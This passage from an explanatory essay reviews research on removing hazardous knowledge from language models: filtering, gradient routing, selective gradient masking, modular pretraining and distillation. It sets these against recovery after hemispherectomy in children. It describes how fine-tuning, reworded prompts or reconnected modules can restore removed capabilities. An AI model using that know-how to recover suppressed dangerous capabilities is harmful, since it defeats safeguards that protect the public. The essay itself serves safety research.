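where c is a constant. Suppose that after some number of steps the product c × variance × steps is 3 for a dominant component, which gives a recovery of 95 percent. A minor component with a hundredth of the variance would have recovered only 3 percent. The dominant components recover quickly because many texts share them, so retraining on some of the forgotten material also restores the rest. A shared readout would have the same effect, although a dominant component is a direction in the activations and not a stage of recall.

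If this is right, unlearning should last longer when it acts on the minor components. Xiao and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The original model got 57.6 percent right. They started from a method called MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP layers' outputs on forget-set text to stop resembling the originals. They also tried CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the training gradients. After unlearning, they retrained each model on 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest:

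| Unlearning method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With minor components only | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With CIR and minor components only | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Focusing on the minor components did little by itself, which the explanation does not easily account for. It helped more in combination with CIR, and the combined method lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 65.1 to 64.7 percent. CIR also works by avoiding dominant components, so its success fits the explanation.

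None of this shows that the knowledge is gone. According to the formula, enough training also reverses changes along minor components, but more slowly. Xiao and colleagues argue that the training signals along these components mostly cancel out, so an attacker couldn't reliably reverse the changes even with unlimited training steps. Their argument relies on the same simplified model of training, and the obvious test is a much longer retraining run.

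## Confining a capability in order to delete it, or training a fresh network

Hemispheric surgery works best when the disease affects only one side of the brain. Knowledge in an ordinary language model is not confined in this way, so a developer who wants to delete some of it cleanly has to confine it first or start again. Developers can keep the unwanted material out of the training data, confine what the model learns from it to reserved weights and delete those weights after training, or train a fresh network to copy a model that has already unlearned it. These methods all cost more than ordinary unlearning because they change the original training run or require a new one.

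### Leaving the material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. To find these documents, they had another model extract technical terms from 24,453 relevant documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier, which kept nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

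The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. Picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original questions right, so they set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tests.

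The contrast was even clearer after fine-tuning on harmless text, which quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores at all, as one would expect if they had no suppressed knowledge to recover. Circuit breaking trains LoRA patches to scramble a model's activations on harmful text and, despite its name, doesn't ablate a circuit.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about the removed subjects. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

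Dropping whole documents also wastes useful text, because a harmless article may contain a few unwanted sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about a 30th. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology, but their scores in other subjects stayed about the same.

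### How quickly a filtered model catches up

Studies disagree about how much harder filtering is to reverse than unlearning. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-weight models on medical research articles until they predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, the unlearning method that disturbs activations on forget-set text. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

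Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that very little retraining can undo document filtering. Their filtered model, with about a billion weights, matched the unfiltered one after retraining on just 100,000 tokens of medical articles.

Different tests probably explain much of this disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while the other two teams measured loss on research articles after training their models on educational web pages. An unfiltered model trained on few research articles has a loss on them that is easy to match. A filtered model may match it mainly by learning how such articles are written, even with much less medical knowledge.

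Glarou and Jaggi also made their models actively worse at medicine during training. After every 50 ordinary steps on the filtered data, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. The billion-weight model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its general loss barely changed. Their smallest model, with 113 million weights, needed only three times as many tokens as with filtering alone.

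A longer catch-up doesn't necessarily mean more complete removal. The extra steps may have removed medical knowledge that the filtered model learned from the remaining text, or they may only have made the model harder to train on medical text. In either case, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the tokens the model was trained on.

Some developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and that the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

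### Why filters miss things

To filter well, a developer has to find nearly all the unwanted text, because models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from the bits of French quoted in some of its English training documents.

Catching more of the unwanted text means discarding more of the rest. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology classifier from O'Brien and colleagues can find 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags at that setting are hazardous. Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their labels to test the effect of labelling errors. When the labels were already fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A more aggressive filter could compensate, but it also made the models worse at everything else.

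Developers filter out text about a subject to prevent a capability, so even with a perfect classifier they would need to know which text produces that capability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but adds that researchers haven't established which training content leads to which capabilities.

### Gradient routing

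Gradient routing lets the model see the unwanted text but controls which weights learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In their version, each activation a passes through a mask m:

output = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The two terms add up to a, so the model computes what it would without the mask. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by m. If m is 1, the weights behind the activation learn normally, and if m is 0, they receive no gradient through it. The developer chooses m for each piece of text, so different texts can train different parts of the network.

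To remove a capability with gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some of the layers before training. During training, they direct what the model learns from the forget set mainly into these neurons. They then delete the neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on other text to repair any damage. They tested this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. They treat ordinary filtering as the gold standard when the whole forget set is labelled, but gradient routing did better than filtering when they labelled only some of it.

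This advantage comes from what they call absorption, in which the reserved part of the network also learns from related text that nobody labelled. In a model with 303 million weights, they routed a single word, "California", to one number in the residual stream. After training, that number was also closely linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. If a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it, but with gradient routing, much of what the model learns from that document may end up in the weights that the developer plans to delete.

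### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients at activations, which also disrupts learning in earlier layers and still lets the forget set change some ordinary weights. Selective gradient masking instead computes all the gradients normally and then sets some of them to zero just before the weights change. (The LACUNA experiment used a similar restriction to plant facts in chosen weights.)

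The method reserves one attention head and a few dozen MLP neurons in each layer. It then treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole model active | Gradients on ordinary weights set to zero | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model active | Normal | All weights |
| Labelled as safe | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Ordinary weights only |

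The mask on the backward pass keeps labelled unwanted text from changing the ordinary weights. The mask on the forward pass prepares the model for the deletion by training the ordinary weights to predict safe text well without the reserved ones. This should avoid the kind of failure seen in GPT-2 small, where removing some neurons made intact attention heads copy the wrong name.

After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero. As with selective pruning, ordinary fine-tuning can't reactivate the zeroed neurons, so if the capability returns, the network must have learned it in other weights.

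### Why unlabelled text drifts into the reserved weights

Training on unlabelled text can change every weight, yet the reserved weights learn most of the unwanted content. A possible explanation is that the gradient on a neuron's output weight equals the remaining error times the neuron's activity.

Suppose the unwanted material is Spanish. Labelled examples have already trained the reserved neurons to respond to Spanish words, so these neurons are very active when an unlabelled Spanish text appears, and their weights change the most. The reserved neurons also reduce the error left for the other weights to correct. If a word's score should rise by 10 and the reserved weights already supply 9, the remaining error is 1. When the loss is half the squared error, the ordinary weights then change a tenth as much on that example as they would without the reserved weights' contribution.

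Shilov and colleagues found a pattern like this in a 64-million-weight model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They switched off all the masks and measured the gradient, or how strongly text in each language pushed each group of weights to change, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish produced larger gradients in the reserved weights, and English in the ordinary ones. But in the ordinary weights, the gradients from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English. Gradient size therefore explains only part of the effect, and the team suspects that gradient direction matters too.

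To measure how much Spanish still reached the ordinary weights, the team compared the model after deletion with normally trained models that had seen known amounts of Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens a normal model needs for the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7 percent. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. With filtering, leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

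The missing labels in this experiment were chosen at random, so the unlabelled stories resembled the labelled ones. Real classifiers are more likely to miss unusual documents, and the reserved weights might absorb less from such documents.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic test, the team aimed to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They labelled articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier, so the labels contained natural errors. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment (strict filtering). They also applied RMU to a model trained on all the articles.

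They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the original model. The table shows how many tokens of biology this took. It also gives the compute penalty, which is how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

| Method | Biology tokens needed | Compute penalty, general knowledge | Compute penalty, related subjects |
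|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 5% | 38% |
| Strict filtering | 92 million | −15% | 67% |
| Weak filtering | 85 million | −10% | 7% |
| RMU | 13 million | not reported | not reported |

After unlearning with RMU, the model needed about 15% as much retraining to relearn biology as either filtered model. After the deletion, the model trained with selective gradient masking needed about as much as the filtered models, even though, unlike them, it had been trained on all the biology articles. The training set contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so 92 million is a large amount of retraining for this model.

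The masked model's compute penalty on general knowledge is 5 percent in the table and 6 percent elsewhere in the paper. The filtered models have negative penalties because the training time freed by filtering went to other subjects, where they became better than the unfiltered model. The difference between masking and filtering is therefore larger than 5 percent. But the masked model keeps more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strictly filtered one.

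Slow relearning could also mean that masking had damaged the model in general. To check, Shilov and colleagues took versions of the filtered models saved partway through training, with about the same general loss as the masked model, and fine-tuned them on biology in the same way. The masked model needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, so general damage doesn't account for its resistance. But its loss on biology fell faster at first, and the team infers that the method had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

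The masked model was also not good at biology before the reserved weights were deleted, with a compute penalty of 85 percent. This is a drawback for a developer who wants to give trusted users the full version and everyone else the reduced one. Looser masks lowered this penalty to 30 percent, but they also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99 to 88 percent, so more of the biology capability survived.

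### Tests on larger models

The largest test of this approach so far, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), used models with up to 5 billion weights. It gives each sensitive subject its own small MLP module in every layer, alongside a large core that is always active. Text about virology, for example, always trains the virology module, and in most of the experiments it also trains the core about half the time. The developer can later remove any combination of modules, so one training run replaces a separate filtered run for each version of the model. In the main experiment, which had five versions, this took a fifth as much training.

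They report results as a compute ratio, the share of the normal model's training after which that model had the same loss. The ratio should be low for a removed subject and stay low after fine-tuning. In a small model trained on children's stories, the average ratios for removed topics were:

| Method | After removal | After fine-tuning on the removed topics |
|---|---|---|
| Removing modules | 0.77 | 0.86 |
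| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set, and fine-tuning almost completely reversed the effect. Removing modules gave nearly the same results as filtering. Neither ratio is very low, because a model can learn a lot about one kind of children's story from the others.

Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. As before, removing modules worked about as well as filtering. When the team labelled only half of the training data, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, which is further evidence of absorption.

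With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well. The team trained the core without the sensitive subjects, then added a separate LoRA patch for each one. The patches are easy to remove cleanly because the core never learned the subjects, but the method depends on labels as much as filtering does, and it also scored 0.85 with half the labels missing.

As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing modules continued to match filtering closely, and both methods became more resistant to fine-tuning. Part of that increased resistance comes from the test, which fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens per subject, regardless of its size. That was roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training data on each subject, but only about 0.2 percent of the largest model's. The team also trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion weights, and they haven't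 tested how later stages such as instruction tuning affect the separation.

A developer who publishes the weights has to delete the modules, not just switch them off, because turning a module back on fully restores the model's ability in its subject without retraining. A model with its modules switched off is closer to a brain after hemispherotomy, except that anyone with the file can reconnect them.

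### Teaching a fresh network

Gradient masking can't help with a model that already exists. For that case, Lee and colleagues propose discarding the old weights and training a fresh network to copy the model's behaviour. In their oracle experiment, a fresh network relearned about as slowly as the oracle it copied. But a developer who had an oracle wouldn't need to copy it, so Lee and colleagues tested whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher.

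Researchers made a model unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, with one of three standard methods. They then used this model as the teacher in a process called distillation, which trains a student network of the same design, starting from random weights, to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The suppressed knowledge has little effect on the teacher's outputs, so the student has little opportunity to learn it. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

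The student model's quality depends on the teacher's. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt still got 80 percent of additions and subtractions right, but only 1.3 percent of multiplications and divisions. The teacher unlearned with RMU got 62 and 6.8 percent right, respectively, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

Distillation needs far fewer labels than filtering. The developer labels only enough examples to unlearn the capability, less than 0.01 percent of the training data in these experiments, and can use unlabelled text for the rest. But training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing power. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and for them the extra computation is mainly the unlearning step.

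### Trading computing power for robustness

Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it. The student's starting weights are

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

where α sets how much of the old model to erase and β sets the strength of the random noise. With α at 0, the student is an exact copy of the unlearned model. With α and β both at 1, it starts from random weights. Suppose a weight is 0.50, the noise is 0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The new weight is then 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and the team found that shrinking alone can work too.

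The student then learns from the undamaged unlearned model until it recovers at least 95 percent of that model's performance on the material it should keep, or has gone through the training data once. A larger α does more damage, so repairing it takes more training. It also destroys more of the hidden capability, which the unlearned model's outputs don't help to restore.

Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale from 0, where the student relearns as easily as the unlearned model, to 1, where it resists relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in line with the computing power used, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the computing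 power.

These results come from small models the team had trained itself. The team also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with about 2 billion weights, to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. They shrank every weight by a quarter and retrained the model on only 0.015 percent as much text as its original training used. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 4.88 percent lower on average. Some competing methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The team thinks longer distillation would have repaired more of the damage, and a developer with access to the original data could test this.

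### Overlapping subjects and longer retraining

None of these methods can remove knowledge that a useful capability also needs. In the Wikipedia experiment, even weak filtering made the model slightly worse at medicine and chemistry, because the biology articles had helped it learn those subjects. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a harmful capability overlaps heavily with a useful one. The problem is probably worse for general skills such as planning or persuasion, because examples of them occur throughout ordinary text and a developer has no obvious set of documents to filter or route.

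Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a dangerous skill. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better in larger models, but they warn that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn from the few passages that a filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models in use today.

Even complete removal can't stop a model from learning the capability again. All four models in the Wikipedia experiment eventually predicted biology as well as the original. Teaching a subject from the beginning can also take little compute. The fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors.

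## What the remaining brain and the remaining weights can take over

Removing a hemisphere removes the cortex that produced the seizures, but the child can regain some of the functions that cortex performed. Many children learn to speak again after losing the left hemisphere, which handles language in most adults, and most can walk. The remaining hemisphere must be performing these functions, so deleting the parts that perform a function doesn't guarantee that the function stays lost. Studies of recovery usually pool removals with disconnections, because the diseased hemisphere can no longer contribute in either case.

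### Language after surgery on the left side

*Is a lone right hemisphere enough?* (2013) describes a boy, EB, who had a left hemispherectomy at two and a half. He lost his language at first (aphasia), but recovered within two years apart from some trouble finding words. At 14 his language was close to normal, though his vocabulary lagged slightly.

Older children can recover too, but less completely. *Late plasticity for language in a child's non-dominant hemisphere* (Hertz-Pannier, Chiron and colleagues, 2002) describes a boy with Rasmussen encephalitis who had learned to speak normally before his epilepsy began at five and a half. A functional MRI scan before surgery showed his language areas on the left. After a left hemispherotomy at nine, he had profound aphasia and could no longer read. He soon understood speech again, but his speaking and reading returned more slowly and only in part.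 A scan at ten and a half showed language activity on the right, mostly in areas that mirrored the old ones on the left.

The earlier scan had not detected activity in most of those areas, but the team still thinks the boy was drawing on a network that had always spanned both hemispheres, with understanding shared more evenly between them than speaking. His fast recovery fits this, because a skill that returns quickly was probably partly there already, though a single child with no comparison can't establish it. Dormant backup heads in a language model are just as hard to detect while the main circuit works, but they compensate immediately, whereas the boy needed time to learn.

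*Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) discusses six children who had left hemispherotomies in Paris between the ages of 4.1 and 8.4. All of them regained speech, and their verbal comprehension scores became normal over 3 to 8.3 years. They remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words, producing sentences and listing words from a category.

These cases are more encouraging than the average. *Language after childhood hemispherectomy* (2020) pooled 17 studies of 205 people tested 1 to 15 years after surgery. After left-sided operations, average scores for three of the four language skills were more than 1.5 standard deviations below the norm, which is lower than about 93 percent of people the same age. Sentence comprehension scores were higher. Scores after right-sided operations were also low, at around 1.5 standard deviations below the norm,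 and children with malformed cortex did worst whichever side they had lost. Some of the impairment must therefore come from the disease rather than from a limit on what the right hemisphere can learn.

The results for reading are similar. Pitt Med's *Overheard*, an interview with researchers who tested people with only one hemisphere, reports about 80 percent accuracy at recognising both words and faces, whichever hemisphere remained. However, *Literacy-related skills among children after left or right hemispherectomy* reports that both groups scored below average on standardised tests, and that children who had kept the left hemisphere learned to read sooner. The right hemisphere can evidently learn to read, but it seems to take longer.

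The evidence that younger children recover best is mixed. *Predicting Language Outcome After Left Hemispherotomy* (2021), a review of 58 studies, found no significant link between age at surgery and later language. The best predictor was how well the child spoke before surgery, although children who spoke well also risked getting worse. A review of 43 children, summarised in *Surgical Treatment of Pediatric Epileptic Encephalopathies*, found that the cause of the epilepsy mattered most. Age at surgery may be the wrong thing to measure, because the right hemisphere can take over language during the disease, years before surgery. In the 58-study review, children who were younger at the time of injury were more likely to have language in the right hemisphere.

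Adults can recover much less. According to *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody*, people who had a large left-sided stroke in infancy develop language in the normal range in the right hemisphere, but an adult's right hemisphere can do little to replace language lost to a stroke. *Aphasia after hemispherectomy in an adult with early onset epilepsy and hemiplegia* describes a man of 55 whose left hemisphere had been damaged since a car accident at the age of five. Before surgery, doctors briefly put that hemisphere to sleep with a drug, and he could still speak and follow commands. But after a left functional hemispherectomy, he had trouble producing speech. He had apparently been using both hemispheres, and the short test overestimated what the right one could do alone.

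### Walking and grasping

Leg movement recovers far better than hand movement. At the last follow-up, 77 percent of the 455 children in *Determinants of Functional Outcome after Pediatric Hemispherotomy* could walk unaided and 68 percent could speak. Only 8 percent could grasp with the affected hand, and none of the 61 children with Rasmussen encephalitis could.

Some of this is preservation rather than recovery, since most of these patients were already weak on one side before surgery. Bergeron, Barthélemy and colleagues (2026), in *Motor Recovery After a Hemispherectomy*, cite a series of 115 children in which weakness stayed the same in 54 percent, worsened in 36 percent and improved in 10 percent. They also cite a study by Küpper and colleagues of 102 patients. Fifty could grasp with the weaker hand before surgery. Thirty of them lost the ability, and 5 of the other 52 gained it. All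 25 who could grasp afterwards had brain damage dating from before or around birth.

The corticospinal tract, which carries commands from the cortex to the spinal cord, starts out with many immature branches. Most of the surplus disappears in the first eight months after birth, leaving 80 to 95 percent of the fibres crossing to the opposite side of the body. If one hemisphere is damaged before then, the healthy hemisphere can keep its uncrossed branches and use them to control the hand on its own side. After that period, few such branches remain.

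Walking depends less on the corticospinal tract and can also use pathways that start in the brainstem, some of which receive signals from both hemispheres. In 1968, Lawrence and Kuypers cut the corticospinal tract on both sides in animals. The animals were limp at first, then recovered the ability to walk and climb, but never regained fine hand movements. When the experimenters then cut the inner brainstem pathways, the animals' gross movements became severely impaired again, which is good evidence that these pathways had supported the recovery.

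Researchers disagree about how far this counts as reorganisation. *Against cortical reorganisation* argues that a damaged brain doesn't freely reassign its regions to new functions, and points out that recovery from a stroke around birth is often poor, with most patients left with lifelong disabilities. The findings on language and movement are compatible with that view, since both return mainly where the healthy side already had suitable regions or fibres.

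### An argument from surgery to AI

The surgical comparison suggests an argument about ablated circuits:

1. Disconnecting a hemisphere leaves an active source of seizures.
2. Pathways that survive the cut let that source act again.
3. Ablating a circuit likewise leaves the capability encoded in the network.
4. So retraining will re-engage the capability.

The claims about the brain hold up well, with some qualifications. The claims about networks need more revision.

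**A disconnected hemisphere stays active.** It produces epileptic discharges and slow waves that EEG picks up, but it also keeps some of its normal organisation. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) describes functional MRI scans of eight patients whose disconnected hemisphere was intact enough to analyse. In that hemisphere, activity still rose and fell together across parts of the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active together during daydreaming and remembering. This activity did not correlate significantly with activity on the other side.

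Disconnection does change the tissue, though, and the change seems to depend on the disease. Hawasli, Chacko and colleagues (2017), in *Electrophysiological Sequelae of Hemispherotomy in Ipsilateral Human Cortex*, recorded from the cortex of five children during surgery, before and after the cut. Electrical activity weakened across all frequencies in the three who had had strokes. In the two with hemimegalencephaly or Rasmussen encephalitis, it grew stronger at the lowest and highest frequencies. The source of the seizures may also fade over time. Cui and colleagues found that discharges on the disconnected side increased at first but were fewer and weaker at two years.

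A stored fact in a language model is active only in a limited sense. The model may still retrieve it when a prompt requires it, but the model computes nothing between prompts, and no activity builds up behind the cut.

**Surviving pathways let the diseased hemisphere act again.** The repeat operations show that surviving fibres explain some relapses, but there are other causes. Besides the child with residual fibres, Cui and colleagues report a second child whose seizures returned after developing hydrocephalus. A shunt brought the seizures under control.

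The argument also omits how often disconnection works. In *Two-year outcomes following modified transsylvian peri-insular hemispherotomy*, disconnection stopped disabling seizures in every patient, so surgical results give no general reason to expect a disconnected source of seizures to cause them again.

**Whether ablation leaves a capability encoded depends on the method.** A hemispherotomy always leaves the tissue in place, but an ablation may spare, damage or delete the weights that store a capability. Guo and colleagues only suppressed an answer when they masked weights chosen by their effect on the output. Shilov and colleagues removed most of a model's biology knowledge by deleting the weights they had reserved for it. Researchers therefore have to test each method rather than assume from the comparison with surgery that the capability remains.

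Retraining doesn't necessarily re-engage a capability, even one that is still encoded, because the result depends on the training data. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, retraining on a few of the forgotten photographs could bring the faces back, but retraining on unrelated images did not.

One can defend the weaker conclusion that if a capability is still encoded, suitable retraining should restore it with fewer examples than an oracle model needs. The restored capability may also run on different components, much as EB had to use his right hemisphere for language.

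### A seizure spreads, a capability is learned

The return of a capability under retraining has more in common with the return of language than with the return of a seizure, though it is treated like the latter in the argument. A seizure that spreads through a residual connection needs no learning, because the discharge travels along fibres that were already there. A child regains speech through practice, as the remaining hemisphere changes, and fine-tuning also works by changing the weights that remain.

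The closest equivalent of a residual connection after surgery is a new prompt, which can reach stored knowledge by an intact route without any change to the weights. After a developer ablates a readout, different wording may therefore get around the ablation immediately, and further training may repair the readout or build a replacement.

Training can even restore a capability that nobody meant to reward, as it did with the forgotten names in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues. But a model can't relearn anything if its weights never change, whereas a brain inevitably keeps changing after surgery.

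### How freely each can rewire

An optimiser can adjust any weight that the trainer hasn't frozen, apart from special cases such as neurons whose weights are all zero. It can change distant layers in the same step without needing to grow a connection across a gap. In a human brain, learning mostly adjusts existing connections, and new long tracts rarely form after infancy. An eight-year-old who loses the left motor cortex may practise for years without regaining a useful grip in the right hand.

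The hand's poor recovery is therefore a bad guide to recovery in networks. The hand recovers poorly because few routes to it remain. A transformer doesn't have this shortage, since all its components read from and write to the same residual stream. A developer could imitate the shortage by freezing weights during training, but anyone with a copy of the model can unfreeze them. Recovery in brains is more likely to understate than overstate what retraining can do.

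Surgeons know what the corpus callosum does and where it runs, but they can't see every fibre that survives an operation. When an operation fails, it is usually because the surgeon missed part of a known target. Researchers can read every weight in a model and confirm that each one they targeted is zero, but they know what very few of the weights do. An ablation can therefore remove every targeted weight and still fail because the researchers misidentified which weights to target.

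Researchers can estimate how much an ablated model retained by comparing it with an oracle, a model that was never trained on the removed ability. When EB recovered his language in two years, his doctors couldn't tell how much his right hemisphere had known beforehand, because doctors can't compare a child with an otherwise identical one who has never heard speech.

### What carries over

Surgery supports the warning that a good outcome can hide the fact that the source of the problem is intact. It also supports the warning that after part of a system is deleted, the rest can learn to do what that part did if it has suitable components and something to learn from.

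A complete surgical cut lasts because nerve fibres rarely regrow. Ablation is less durable because fine-tuning can reconnect a surviving circuit by changing a few weights. A developer has to retrain the model to find out whether a particular ablation removed a capability or how much training would restore it, and can't infer either from the results of brain surgery.
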